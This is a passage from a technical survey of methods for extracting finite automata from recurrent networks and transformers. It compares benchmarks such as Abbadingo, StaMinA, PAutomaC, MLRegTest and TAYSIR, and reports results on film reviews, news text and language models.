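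The amount of data mattered far more than the number of states. With about 39% fewer strings, the typical error on 64-state machines rose from 0.4% to nearly the level of random guessing. An early wrong merge imposes false constraints on later ones, so one mistake leads to more. At the second-sparsest level, larger machines had lower errors than smaller ones, but they also had more strings per state (117 for the largest, 39 for the smallest). Larger machines seem to need more strings per state, since 63 per state were too few for 512 states.

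This scarcity is not a serious obstacle for extraction, because an experimenter with a network trained on a 512-state language could label all 4.2 million strings by running the network. To test extraction, Abbadingo would need such networks and would have to score the extracted machines against the networks' answers. It is also unclear how well a network would learn a large random machine, and a poor score could come from the training as easily as from the extraction. Researchers still use random binary machines with sparse data to test learning algorithms, as in *Learning DFAs by Evolving Short Sequences of Merges* (Guillaumier and Abela, 2021).

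### Larger alphabets

In *A Framework for the Competitive Evaluation of Model Inference Techniques*, Walkinshaw, Bogdanov and colleagues designed StaMinA around models of software. A program may respond to dozens of events, but most of its states allow only a few of them. They studied 20 published software models and found that most states had one or two transitions in and out, while one or two states acted as hubs. They then adapted an algorithm for generating complex networks so that it produced machines with this structure.

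The competition had 100 machines of about 50 states each, with alphabets of 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 symbols. Each alphabet size had four amounts of training data: the full sample, a half, a quarter and an eighth. Almost all random strings over a large alphabet would be rejected, so the organisers generated accepted strings by random walks through the machine. They made rejected strings by editing accepted ones, with three edits on average. A solution had to reach 0.99 on the harmonic mean of the share of accepted strings and the share of rejected strings that it labelled correctly, a measure on which a machine that rejects everything scores 0.

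Heule and Verwer describe the winning program, DFASAT, in *Software Model Synthesis using Satisfiability Solvers*. DFASAT begins with greedy merges, as EDSM does. When there is too little data to support each decision, it turns the remaining problem into a logical formula and passes it to an exact solver. The table shows average scores for EDSM and DFASAT.

| Alphabet | EDSM, full sample | EDSM, one eighth | DFASAT, full sample | DFASAT, one eighth |
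|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| 50 | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

Larger alphabets made the problems harder for EDSM, but on sparse data DFASAT did best with the largest alphabets. Its merging rule uses the set of symbols each state allows, which identifies a state much better when there are 50 symbols than when there are two. Heule and Verwer also note that random walks over a small alphabet often repeat the same string, so the small-alphabet problems had fewer distinct training strings. Part of the effect of alphabet size in this table therefore comes from sample size.

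The scores are also weak evidence of whether DFASAT found the right machine. On most of the problems with reduced samples, no single automaton reached 0.99. Heule and Verwer collected about 100 automata per problem and accepted a string if at least 10% of them accepted it. Such a vote can label strings very well, but it doesn't produce a single 50-state diagram to read. StaMinA's scoring could not penalize this because participants submitted only labels. Walkinshaw and colleagues suggest asking participants for the machines themselves in future, which would allow a structural comparison with the target.

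In the ZULU competition, participants could query an oracle for the labels of strings they chose. Replacing the oracle with a trained network would turn the competition into a test of black-box extraction.

### Probabilistic machines

In PAutomaC, participants received strings generated by an unknown probabilistic machine and had to estimate the probabilities of a set of test strings. Verwer and colleagues generated the problems from three kinds of machine. In a deterministic probabilistic automaton, the symbols seen so far determine the current state. In a nondeterministic probabilistic automaton or a hidden Markov model, several paths can produce the same string, so the string's probability is the sum of those paths' probabilities.

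The winning team, Shibata and Yoshinaka, used Gibbs sampling, which averages over many possible machines instead of choosing one. But a state-merging method from the Llorens team did better on the deterministic problems. So the best method depended on the kind of machine that generated the data, which nobody knows in advance with a real source.

Some distributions that a small nondeterministic machine produces can be approximated well only by exponentially larger deterministic machines. If a network has learned such a distribution well, a method that returns only deterministic machines may therefore need a huge number of states even when the extraction is correct. PAutomaC could not have shown this because it scored only the probabilities and ignored the structure of the learned machines.

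### MLRegTest

The competitions draw their targets at random, so their results give little information about which kinds of rule make a language hard. MLRegTest, which van der Poel and colleagues built for training networks, sorts its 1,800 languages into 16 classes by the kind of rule that determines which strings belong to a language. The minimal DFAs have 2 to 613 states, with a median of 11, and the alphabets have 4, 16 or 64 letters.

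Each rule refers to small patterns of letters, which can occur in a string in three ways. A substring is a run of neighbouring letters, so "aa" occurs in "caac". A subsequence may have gaps, so "aa" also occurs in "cacac". On a tier, letters outside a chosen set are ignored. If the tier contains a and e, "aa" occurs in "acca" but not in "aceca", where an e comes between the two a's.

The classes also differ in how the rule uses these patterns. The last column gives the mean accuracy of the networks that van der Poel and colleagues trained.

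| What the rule can say | Example | Classes | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain patterns must not occur | No "aa" | 3 | 0.838 |
| At least one of certain patterns must occur | Some "aa" | 3 | 0.832 |
| Any combination of "and", "or" and "not" | If "aa" occurs, so does "ab" | 5 | 0.850 |
| Counting up to a fixed limit, and other first-order rules | "aa" occurs at least twice | 3 | 0.837 |
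| Counting in cycles | An even number of a's | 2 | 0.775 |

The Tomita languages fit into this scheme. Language 4 forbids the substring 000, language 7 forbids the subsequence 1010, and membership in languages 5 and 6 depends on symbol counts modulo a fixed number. But seven languages are too few to separate the effect of the rule from the effects of other factors.

Van der Poel and colleagues used decision algorithms to check that each language belongs to its intended class and not to a simpler one. They argue that random generation would not have produced this variety. When they generated random automata, on average about 88% of the resulting languages could be defined just by forbidding substrings. This result does not apply directly to Abbadingo, whose random machines had exactly one transition per state and symbol. The automata van der Poel and colleagues generated were nondeterministic.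 Such a machine can be in many states at once and accepts if any of those states accepts, so with many transitions it accepts most long strings.

Each language comes with training sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 strings, half of them accepted. The drop on border pairs averages about 15 points but varies widely between types of network. In the table, short strings have 20 to 29 symbols and long ones have 31 to 50.

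| Network | Short random | Short border | Long random | Long border |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent | 0.948 | 0.714 | 0.850 | 0.662 |
| GRU | 0.976 | 0.845 | 0.966 | 0.846 |
| LSTM | 0.947 | 0.748 | 0.911 | 0.713 |
| Transformer | 0.961 | 0.758 | 0.881 | 0.690 |

The four network types score within three points of one another on short random strings but differ by up to 13 points on short border pairs. An experimenter who used only random strings would conclude that the choice of network hardly matters. All four short random scores are above the overall average of 0.944 that van der Poel and colleagues report for the same test. The two sets of averages presumably weight the languages differently, so comparisons within the table are safer than comparisons between tables.

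### What predicts difficulty

The number of states in the minimal DFA predicted accuracy poorly. Across all the tests, the rank correlation between the two was only −0.10, where −1 would mean that accuracy always fell as the number of states rose. For networks trained on 100,000 strings, it was −0.17. The size of the syntactic monoid, a larger algebraic description of the same language, predicted accuracy no better. The strongest correlation van der Poel and colleagues found was about −0.5, for GRUs trained on the most data and tested on short border pairs. State count may therefore matter more once a network has enough data and the test is strict enough to reveal its mistakes.

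A need to count in cycles was a clearer sign that a language would be hard to learn. The language of strings with an even number of a's needs only a two-state automaton. Van der Poel and colleagues trained networks on 1,000 strings of this language over 16 letters and tested them on long border pairs. The GRU was right 99.96% of the time and the transformer 80.92%, while the LSTM and the simple recurrent network did no better than chance. The GRU's success shows that the 1,000 strings contained enough information to learn the rule.

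The other differences between rules were small or irregular. Rules about substrings were slightly easier than rules about subsequences or tiers (0.851 against 0.833 to 0.836), but this difference disappeared when van der Poel and colleagues examined each type of network separately. The star-free class, which ranks high in logical complexity, had the highest accuracy, 0.884. The researchers suspect that the 30 languages they chose for it happened to be easy.

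Larger alphabets were easier to learn on average, with accuracy rising from 0.812 for four letters to 0.856 for 64. GRUs were an exception and did best with 16. However, a language that is easier to learn may take more queries to extract, because L* has to try every symbol in every state. One TAYSIR team needed 129 membership queries to extract a two-state machine over 64 symbols, one for the empty string and 64 for each state. A two-state machine over two symbols would need five.

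Some of these results may depend on the training settings. Van der Poel and colleagues chose one configuration for each type of network, based on 32 languages with 16 letters. They tried only two learning rates, and only the GRU received the higher one, so its lead might be smaller after more careful tuning. The length of the training strings may also matter. Van der Poel and colleagues think that short strings may be especially important, and they note that Delétang and colleagues found in 2023 that recurrent networks could learn to count in cycles. The training data in that study included strings of fewer than 19 symbols, while MLRegTest's training strings have at least 20.

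Long strings also cause trouble for state merging. Soubki and Heinz (2023) tried EDSM and two similar algorithms on MLRegTest, and all three performed worse than the neural networks. The theory had led them to expect better results, and they point to the length of the shortest training strings. A tree built from strings of 20 or more symbols has labels only at the far ends of its branches, so most merges combine few labels and give EDSM little evidence. In extraction, the experimenter can avoid this by running the network on every prefix, as Merrill and Tsilivis did.

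MLRegTest would need a fixed set of trained networks before it could serve as an extraction benchmark. Researchers could then check each extracted machine exactly against the known automaton, but to test fidelity they would need new border pairs from each extracted machine.

### TAYSIR's networks and scoring

In *TAYSIR Competition*, Eyraud, Lambert and colleagues (2023) trained more than 10,000 networks and selected 21 for the contest. Participants received each network with its validation data, could inspect its internal states, and could submit any kind of model that processes sequences. More than 40 teams registered, but only seven submitted anything.

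The first track had 11 networks that accept or reject strings. Seven had learned languages from MLRegTest, two had learned a context-free language (a kind that a finite automaton may not be able to recognize), and two classified proteins as enzymes or non-enzymes. Ten were recurrent and one was a transformer. Five of the recurrent networks read each string in both directions, so their hidden vectors after a prefix also depend on later symbols. This is a problem for methods that treat hidden vectors as states, but not for methods that use only the outputs.

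The second track had ten networks that predict the next symbol, nine of them recurrent. Their training data came from PAutomaC and from SPiCe, the next-symbol prediction contest, and included natural language, software and protein sequences.

Eyraud and colleagues measured errors against the network's outputs even when they knew the correct labels, so TAYSIR tested fidelity. The score, which participants tried to minimize, also included computing costs:

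Score = ½ · C · error + ¼ · (model's memory / network's memory) + ¼ · (model's time / network's time)

The error is the share of disagreements in the first track and the mean squared error in the second. C is 1 in the first track and a large constant in the second, where the raw errors are tiny.

The memory term worked poorly. A model that always returned the same answer already used about 120 megabytes in the organisers' set-up, and this overhead varied with software library versions. On network 2, the team kawa_yo had an error rate of 0.001% and scored 0.066 (lower is better), while the eventual winners made no errors but scored 0.089. The gap came almost entirely from a 31-megabyte difference in memory use, which counted as much as 4.6 percentage points of error. kawa_yo led on seven of the 11 networks in the first track, mostly through lower memory use.

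Memory and time also do not measure how easily a person can read a model. In *Testing-based Black-box Extraction of Simple Models from RNNs and Transformers*, Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig (2023) calculate that a DFA with 1,000 states and ten symbols takes only 37 kilobytes. It would be scored as very simple, although nobody could take in its 10,000 transitions.

### What the extracted machines looked like

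The overall winners, Muškardin and colleagues, used L* and KV and searched for counterexamples by testing. The runners-up, Mayr, Yovine and colleagues, also used L* but replaced equivalence queries with random samples, as described in *Results of Neural-Checker Toolbox in Taysir 2023 Competition* (2023). The table shows how often their machines disagreed with the networks in the first track, with the number of states in brackets.

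| Network | Training data | Network's accuracy | Muškardin and colleagues | Mayr and colleagues | One fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | MLRegTest, counting in cycles | 99.8% | 7.5% (7,708) | 8.4% (38,400) | about 50% |
| 2 to 5 | MLRegTest, simpler rules | 99.8% to 100% | 0% (5 to 9) | 0% (5 to 10) | about 50% |
| 6 | MLRegTest, star-free | 99.7% | 0.002% (18) | 0.001% (2) | about 50% |
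| 7 (transformer) | MLRegTest, forbidden substrings | 100% | 0% (2) | 0% (2) | about 50% |
| 8 | Enzymes | 73.0% | 32.7% | 32.7% (1) | 32.7% |
| 9 | Context-free | 63.9% | 0.7% (about 200) | 3.1% (33,700) | 7.3% |
| 10 | Context-free | 64.7% | 1.5% (about 1,500) | 5.2% (18,300) | 6.8% |
| 11 | Enzymes | 59.8% | 0.8% (about 500) | 2.2% (16,000) | 29.0% |

The error rates come from the organisers' results because the winners' report misprints 7.5% as 0.075%. The last column shows the error of a model that gives the network's more common answer to every string. For networks 9 to 11, this error is inferred from other entries. On network 9, for example, the errors of kawa_yo and the organisers' baseline add up to exactly 100%, which suggests that each gave a single fixed answer.

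Network 1's training language has a DFA with at most 613 states, the largest size in MLRegTest, and the network classified 99.8% of the test strings correctly. If the organisers used the same strings for both measurements, the true automaton would have disagreed with the network only 0.2% of the time. The winning machine had over 7,000 more states than the true automaton and disagreed 7.5% of the time, while a machine with only 200 states disagreed 12% of the time.

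Muškardin and colleagues suspected that this network behaved like a context-free language. Its target language was regular, so the complexity more likely came from the network's mistakes, which query learning reproduces. A method that tolerates some disagreement with the network might have found the simpler rule that covers nearly all strings.

Networks 2 and 4 had different architectures but had learned the same language. Muškardin and colleagues extracted an eight-state machine from network 2 and a five-state machine from network 4, and neither machine made any errors in the test. L* and KV return minimal machines, so the two machines recognize different languages and at most one can be the true automaton. With stronger testing, the extraction from network 2 produced a ten-state machine instead. The sampled test strings were evidently too easy to reveal the differences between these machines.

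The results for network 6 support the same conclusion. The two-state machine made about one error in 100,000 strings, and the 18-state machine made about two. A stronger search found many counterexamples to the 18-state machine, which then grew substantially. Mayr and colleagues accepted the two-state machine after a random test with ε = δ = 0.01, but every string in that test had 22 symbols, so the guarantee covers only strings of that length.

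On networks 9 to 11, the extracted machines agreed with the networks much more often than the networks agreed with their training labels. Network 11 classified only 59.8% of the proteins correctly, yet the winners' machine agreed with it on 99.2% of them, a substantial improvement on the 71% achievable by always giving the same answer. But the machine mostly describes how a poor classifier decides, and it provides little evidence about enzymes. On network 10, the runners-up's machine had 18,300 states but improved on a fixed answer by less than two percentage points.

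No one succeeded on network 8. Mayr and colleagues found that running extraction for longer made their models larger and less accurate, so they submitted one that rejects every string. Muškardin and colleagues did only 0.02 percentage points better.

The organisers' baseline, which clusters hidden states, had error rates near 50% on networks 2 to 6. Eyraud and colleagues had removed the networks on which the baseline worked almost perfectly, so these error rates are little evidence about clustering in general. The remaining networks were by design too hard for at least one simple method, so success rates in the contest are not estimates for ordinary networks either.

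### The second track

Muškardin and colleagues adapted their method to probabilities by sorting the network's outputs into intervals, usually 10 to 20 of them. They learned a Moore machine, an automaton in which each state has an output, and used each interval's average as the predicted probability. They won nine of the ten tasks with machines of 55 to 1,412 states. Mayr and colleagues learned deterministic probabilistic automata with 4 to 218 states and won the remaining task, which used a network trained on software data. None of their machines passed the random test for equivalence.

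The winners' mean squared errors were all below one in a million, but this is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because most long strings have very small probabilities. Estimating a probability of 0.01 as 0.009 adds a squared error of one in a million. Estimating a probability of one in a million as zero adds a million times less, even though the model treats a possible string as impossible. The measure therefore depends almost entirely on the most likely strings. PAutomaC's perplexity score is much more sensitive to errors like the second one.

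### Using the suite again

The TAYSIR competition's web page, *Transformers+RNN* (2023), links to an archive with the networks, data and scoring scripts, along with transformers that the contest did not use. Researchers can therefore rescore old methods and test new ones on the same networks. For the seven networks trained on MLRegTest languages, they could compare each extracted machine exactly with the true automaton and test its fidelity on border pairs. They could also report the number of states instead of memory use.

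TAYSIR is weak evidence about transformers because the only one in its first track had a single layer and vectors of 12 numbers, and its behaviour matched a two-state machine. More recently, *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Bakalova, 2026) describes a method for rewriting small transformers as short programs, rather than automata, in a language that mirrors their architecture. The method works on transformers that have learned simple algorithmic and formal-language tasks well enough to handle longer strings. TAYSIR's rules would allow such a program, but comparing its readability with a DFA's would need a measure other than the number of states.

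## Tests on real sequences and whether small-language success carries over

Nobody knows the true automaton for film reviews or news text, and there probably isn't one, so an experimenter can't use the product construction, judge whether an extracted automaton has the right number of states, or calculate its distance to the right language. The experimenter can measure only fidelity to the network and accuracy on the data's labels. Both depend on the dataset, which becomes the test distribution whether or not it suits the purpose.

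Accuracy alone is a poor measure of fidelity. If a network labels 82% of reviews correctly and an automaton labels 70% correctly, then with two possible labels they could agree on as few as 52% of the reviews or as many as 88%.

Large vocabularies cause a second problem. Even a two-state machine over 10,000 words has 20,000 transitions, and a sample of text will leave many of those transitions unused because most words are rare. Experimenters therefore either shrink the vocabulary, for instance by replacing words with parts of speech, or accept that some transitions will be missing.

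Baselines also matter more. A fidelity of 75% may be good or poor, depending on what a much simpler model would achieve. Natural baselines include an n-gram model, which predicts the next symbol from the previous n − 1, and a bag-of-words model, which counts words and ignores their order. The comparison is fairest when the baseline, like the extraction method, learns from the network's answers rather than the original labels.

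An n-gram model is a finite automaton whose states record the last few symbols, so comparing it with an extracted automaton compares two machines of the same kind. The extracted automaton's states have to be derived from the network, whereas the n-gram model's are defined in advance.

### A school reader in ten word categories

In *Knowledge Extraction and Recurrent Neural Networks* (1998), Schellhammer, Diederich and colleagues extracted automata from an Elman network trained on sentences from a first-year school reader. They removed sentences with relative clauses or more than eight words, which left 106, and replaced each word with one of ten categories, such as noun, verb or sentence boundary. This produced a single sequence of 643 categories. The network had nine hidden units and learned to predict the next category.

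They clustered its hidden vectors with k-means and kept the most frequent transition for each pair of state and input. Each transition is labeled with a prediction of the next category. In this format, a bigram model is a machine with one state, because its prediction depends only on the current category. A trigram model needs ten states, one for each previous category.

| Predictor | States | Transitions | Correct predictions |
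|---|---|---|---|
| Always "noun" | 1 | 10 | 30% |
| Bigram | 1 | 10 | 48% |
| Extracted automaton | 6 | 34 | 43% |
| Extracted automaton | 10 | 45 | 53% |
| Trigram | 10 | 42 | 62% |
| Extracted automaton | 18 | 62 | 60% |
| Extracted automaton | 22 | 68 | 59% |
| Network | – | – | 69% |

The six-state automaton did worse than a machine with one state, and the ten-state automaton did worse than the trigram model, which has the same number of states and fewer transitions. Schellhammer and colleagues say that the trigram model is more compact and the automaton is easier to understand. The second claim is doubtful, since a state called "the previous word was a verb" is easier to understand than a cluster of hidden vectors. The automata's states did have some meaning, though. Three of the states in the eight-state machine follow nouns, and they differ in how far into the sentence the noun usually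 comes.

All these scores come from the training text, so they show how well each model fits 643 symbols, not how well it would predict new sentences. The 4-gram and 5-gram models scored 72% and 76%, higher than the network, probably because they had memorized parts of the text. Of the 62 different category sequences in the sentences, 43 occur only once.

The study doesn't measure fidelity. Given accuracies of 69% and 60%, the network and the 18-state automaton could have made the same prediction anywhere from 29% to 91% of the time.

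Missing transitions were rare here because the vocabulary was so small, but they show what happens with a larger one. When the automaton had no transition for an input, it jumped to a fixed "rescue" state and predicted a noun. Removing rare transitions from the ten-state machine cut the total from 45 to 23 and raised the share of missing transitions from 1.7% to 10.3%, but the score fell only from 53% to 51%. The score then varied from 49% to 54% depending on the rescue state, so this arbitrary choice affected it more than removing about half of the transitions did.

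### Film reviews and two-state machines

Hou and Zhou (2018), in *Learning with Interpretable Structure from Gated RNN*, measured fidelity on real text, using IMDB film reviews that a network has to classify as positive or negative. They trained five networks of each of four recurrent types on 2,000 reviews. One type, the minimal gated unit (MGU), has a single gate, whereas a GRU has two and an LSTM has three.

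They extracted the automata from 200 test reviews by k-means clustering and kept the full vocabulary of several thousand words. A state is accepting if the network's own classifier labels the centre of its cluster positive. They tried between 2 and 20 clusters, and two worked best. The table gives averages over the five networks of each type. The last column can be calculated from the other three.

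| Network | Network accuracy | Automaton accuracy | Fidelity | Network's mistakes that the automaton repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGU | 0.818 | 0.701 | 0.749 | 63% |
| Simple recurrent | 0.647 | 0.604 | 0.729 | 68% |
| GRU | 0.811 | 0.662 | 0.721 | 66% |
| LSTM | 0.720 | 0.669 | 0.751 | 65% |

A second clustering method, which also takes account of each word's position in its review, gave fidelities between 0.719 and 0.778.

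The last column is the best evidence that these small automata capture something about the networks. The automata were wrong on 30% to 40% of all reviews, but on about two thirds of the reviews that the networks got wrong. If the automata's mistakes had been unrelated to the networks' mistakes, these shares would have been equal. But some of the overlap may exist only because sarcastic or mixed reviews are likely to mislead any simple classifier.

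Fidelity would probably be lower on new reviews. Hou and Zhou built the automata from the same 200 reviews that they used to score them, so that every word would have a transition. If a word occurs only once in those reviews, its transition copies what the network did there. A new review would contain words for which the automaton has no transition. With only 200 reviews, a fidelity of 0.75 also has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way, which is larger than most of the differences between the networks.

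When a two-state machine reads a review, each word either is neutral and leaves the state alone, sends the machine to the accepting state, sends it to the rejecting state, or swaps the two. If no word swaps the states, the result depends only on the last word that isn't neutral. In Hou and Zhou's lists, "wonderful" and "spectacular" are among the words that move a machine into its accepting state, and "dullest" and "confusing" are among those that move one into its rejecting state. Such a machine can't weigh ten good words against three bad ones, so a glowing review that ends with "never boring" may well be rejected.

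A bag-of-words model weighs good words against bad ones, so it is the obvious baseline. Hou and Zhou didn't test one, but published results on IMDB give a rough idea of how it would do. Wang and Niepert (2019), in *State-Regularized Recurrent Neural Networks*, list a classifier that combines word counts with learned word representations and has an error rate of 10.8%, compared with 9.2% for their own best network. Even if the two never made a mistake on the same review, they would still agree on 80% of the test set. None of Hou and Zhou's automata agreed that often with the network it came from. The networks and training data differ, so this isn't a proper comparison, but it suggests that a fidelity of 75% on film reviews is not hard to reach.

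Hou and Zhou also combined five automata by voting. With the second clustering method, the five MGU automata classified 85.0% of the reviews correctly, compared with 81.8% for the average MGU network. The difference is about six reviews out of 200, and voting might have improved the five networks as much. Still, the result is in tension with their claim that an extracted automaton cannot be more accurate than its network on complex tasks. Five two-state automata running in parallel are equivalent to one automaton with at most 32 states, which is still small.

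### Building the states into the network

Wang and Niepert avoid clustering after training by making the network choose among a fixed set of states while it learns. The network stores k vectors, called centroids. At each step it computes a new hidden vector u as usual and compares it with every centroid s_i:

α_i = exp( u·s_i / τ ) / Σ_j exp( u·s_j / τ )

The next hidden state is the average of the centroids, weighted by α. The temperature τ controls how concentrated these weights are. As τ approaches zero, one weight approaches 1 and the network moves between centroids the way a DFA moves between states. To extract the automaton, Wang and Niepert follow the most heavily weighted centroid at each step and keep the most frequent transitions.

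This gave the correct minimal DFA every time on Tomita languages 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7. The networks used only as many of the 50 available centroids as each language required.

The guarantee covers networks such as GRUs, whose hidden state is their only memory. For film reviews, Wang and Niepert used LSTMs, which have a second memory, the cell state, that the centroids don't constrain. In their experiment on balanced brackets, the best type of network settled into just two states, one for accepting and one for rejecting, and tracked the bracket depth in its cell state. With enough training data, it handled brackets nested up to 20 deep with an error rate of 2%. An automaton made from its two states would have lost track of the depth.

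For the reviews, Wang and Niepert list the words most likely to lead to each state. One state's list includes "no", "worst", "terrible" and "poorly", and another's includes "loved", "definitely", "8" and "realistic". A third includes "not", "or", "italian" and "never", which is harder to explain. The lists help a person guess what the states mean, but Wang and Niepert give no fidelity figure for an automaton built from those states.

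The method did improve the networks themselves. It cut the error rate on full reviews from 10.1% to 9.4% for an ordinary LSTM, and from 10.3% to 9.2% for a version whose gates can read the cell state. When the training reviews were only ten words long and the test reviews 200, the second version's error rate fell from 30.1% to 26.2%. So an idea that works perfectly on small languages also helped on real text, though for training networks and not for extracting machines from them.

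### News text and the limits of short memory

In next-word prediction, reducing the vocabulary to ten categories would change the task. *Approximating probabilistic models as weighted finite automata* (2019) keeps about 32,000 words. It transfers the probabilities of an LSTM trained on 132 million words of English broadcast news to an automaton whose structure is fixed in advance. That structure comes from a trigram model pruned to two million n-grams. Each state represents at most the last two words, and when a state has no transition for a word, the automaton backs off to a state that represents a shorter history.

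The aim is to choose the probabilities that minimize the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the network to the automaton. Without backing off, the best choice has a simple form:

p(x | q) = c(x, q) / c(q)

Here c(x, q) is the expected number of times the network produces word x while the automaton is in state q, and c(q) is the sum of c(x, q) over all words x. Each state should therefore use the average of the network's predictions over the histories that lead to it. The algorithm estimates these averages by generating sentences with the network and recording its full distribution at every step. Automata that back off also need a numerical search.

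The formula also shows why text is much harder than a regular language. In a correct DFA for a Tomita language, adding the same ending to any of the strings that lead to one state gives the same result, so treating those strings alike loses no information needed for prediction. In news text, the words "of the" may appear in a report about a trial or in one about a storm, and a state that records only those two words has to predict a blend of what follows in each.

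The table shows perplexity on test data, where lower is better. The last column measures how much of the gap between the ordinary trigram model and the LSTM each model closes, on a logarithmic scale.

| Model | Perplexity | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Trigram model from the training text | 144.4 | 0% |
| Automaton from the LSTM, same structure | 140.8 | 3% |
| Best possible probabilities for that structure | 121.1 | 20% |
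| Automaton from the LSTM, structure taken from the test text | 81 | 66% |
| LSTM | 60.5 | 100% |

The automaton from the LSTM barely beats the simple baseline. The third row shows that a better extraction algorithm could not have helped much, because no choice of probabilities would bring this structure below about 121. That figure assumes the numerical search finds the true optimum. The fourth row uses 11 million n-grams taken from the test text, so no one could achieve its result on new text, but it does show that most of the loss comes from the choice of structure.

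Training a trigram model on 32 million sentences generated by the LSTM, a more obvious method, did worse than the baseline, with a perplexity of 151.8. The pattern was similar on Polish parliamentary text, where perplexity was 185.5 for the ordinary trigram model, 189.3 for the one trained on generated sentences and 177.0 for the best automaton.

Perplexity on real text measures accuracy, so these figures show fidelity only indirectly. An automaton that predicts news text much worse than the LSTM can't be a close copy of the LSTM, but one with a similar perplexity could still make different predictions.

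### Smaller machines at the cost of larger errors

In *PDFA Distillation via String Probability Queries*, Baumgartner and Verwer (2024) extracted deterministic probabilistic automata from the ten networks in TAYSIR's second track, some of which were trained on real data. Their algorithm queries the network only for the probabilities of whole strings, stores the results in a tree and merges states as long as no stored probability changes by more than 0.0001.

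Their automata had 10 to 91 states, compared with 55 to 1,412 for the winners' machines, but had larger errors. The size of the increase varied widely. For network 1, the number of states fell from 866 to 21 and the mean squared error rose about fourfold. For network 10, the number of states fell from 1,412 to 38 and the error rose about 170-fold.

Baumgartner and Verwer treated an automaton as equivalent to its network if the two differed by no more than the same limit of 0.0001 on each of 10,000 random strings. This test is weaker than it looks, because probabilities sum to at most 1 and so at most 10,000 strings can have a probability of 0.0001 or more. An alphabet of 20 symbols gives 3.2 million strings of length five alone, so an automaton that always outputs zero would pass on nearly all long strings. Baumgartner and Verwer compare their errors only with the winners', so it isn't clear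 how much better their small automata are than one that always outputs zero.

### How much of a transformer an n-gram model explains

The same question arises for transformers. Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, trained a transformer with 160 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. Nguyen then compared its most likely next token with the predictions of n-gram rules based on the same training data. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

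A rule takes up to seven of the latest tokens and keeps each one, drops it or replaces it with a wildcard that matches any token. It then finds every place in the training data that fits the resulting pattern and counts which tokens come next. After "the tired dog", for example, one rule counts what follows those exact words, while another counts what follows "the", then any word, then "dog".

| Method, with up to seven tokens of context | Agreement with the transformer |
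|---|---|
| Longest context found in the training data | 56.7% |
| Best of the rules that keep the latest tokens | 65.6% |
| Best of the rules that may also drop tokens | 71.1% |
| Best of all 378 rules | 78.0% |

Only the first row measures fidelity in the usual sense, because only that method predicts without using the transformer. For the other rows, Nguyen picks the rule that comes closest to the transformer's distribution, separately for each token. Even with only eight rules to choose from, as in the second row, choosing after the fact adds nine points. Nguyen calls the rules descriptions, not explanations, since nothing predicts in advance which rule will fit. On Wikipedia, with a larger transformer, the best rule agreed with the model 68% of the time.

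Each added token of context improves agreement by less. The first method agrees with the transformer 30.0% of the time with one token of context, 48.7% with three and 55.9% with six. Written as an automaton, it has a separate state for every context of up to seven tokens in the training data, which is far too many for a person to read. Even an n-gram machine of this size disagrees with the transformer on more than 40% of predictions for text written for small children.

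Nguyen also trained the same model five times, with the data in a different order each time. Some n-gram rule usually came close to the models' predictions where all five were similar, but no single rule could match them all where they disagreed. How often two networks trained on the same data agree may therefore be another useful benchmark for extraction. An automaton that matches its network less than 100% of the time may be missing only quirks of that training run.

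An n-gram model can match a transformer's predictions more closely than an automaton does, even when the language has a true automaton. *In-Context Language Learning* (2024) tests how transformers continue example strings from an unfamiliar, artificial regular language. It compares next-symbol distributions by total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The large transformer's predictions were at an average distance of 0.36 from the true language and 0.31 from an automaton learner that uses the Baum–Welch algorithm, a standard method for fitting hidden Markov models. They were only 0.21 from a trigram model of the example strings. A small neural network that reweights such n-gram statistics came closer still.

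The true automaton therefore describes this transformer's predictions less faithfully than counts of symbol triples do. The result concerns languages learned from a few examples in the prompt, so it doesn't apply directly to networks trained on one language for a long time. But it is a good reason to include an n-gram baseline in every extraction study, including those on regular languages.

### Large language models

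Most work on large language models does not try to copy the whole model. *LUNA* (2023) points out that earlier studies dealt mainly with recurrent networks that classify sequences. A language model that generates text has a much larger range of outputs, and each token depends on all the earlier ones.

*PoLLMgraph* (2024) uses a state machine to detect hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. It reduces the model's hidden vectors to a few dimensions (K) with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which they vary most. It then either divides each dimension into M equal intervals, giving M^K cells, or groups the vectors with a Gaussian mixture model. A probabilistic model describes how the language model moves between these cells or groups as it generates text.

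The first option uses the grid of Omlin and Giles but first reduces the vector to a few dimensions, which makes the grid feasible. Two intervals for each of 4,000 dimensions would give 2^4000 cells, while five intervals for each of three dimensions give 125. The reduction discards most of the vector, so the cells can't hold enough information to reproduce the model's text. They only need to preserve whatever separates true answers from false ones, and the machine should be tested on how well it does that.

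Two other projects use hidden Markov models to steer a language model. A hidden Markov model moves randomly between hidden states and produces one token from each. *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (2024) treats them as "white-box approximations" of the language model and uses them to make its text satisfy logical constraints, such as including a certain keyword. *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025) uses them to estimate how likely a sentence is to end up with a desired attribute.

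The language model still writes the text. The smaller machine calculates the probability that the text will meet the requirement if it continues in a certain way, which would take too much computation with the language model. A hidden Markov model can calculate this efficiently because the future depends only on its current state.

"White-box" here means that a computer can do exact calculations with the machine, not that a person can read it. A hidden Markov model with h hidden states and V tokens has h² + hV + h parameters, or about 222 million for 4,096 states and 50,000 tokens.

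### The case against small benchmarks

Results are clearly worse on real data than on small languages. Several methods recover most or all of the Tomita languages exactly, while the automata for film reviews agree with their networks about three quarters of the time and the automaton for news text hardly improves on a trigram model. Critics of small benchmarks can give several reasons why the small languages were easier to recover than they seemed.

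The most obvious objection to the Tomita languages is that their automata and alphabet are small. Even Wang and colleagues, who rely on these languages, say they should be easy to learn. Van der Poel and colleagues also object that researchers had not worked out the languages' abstract properties.

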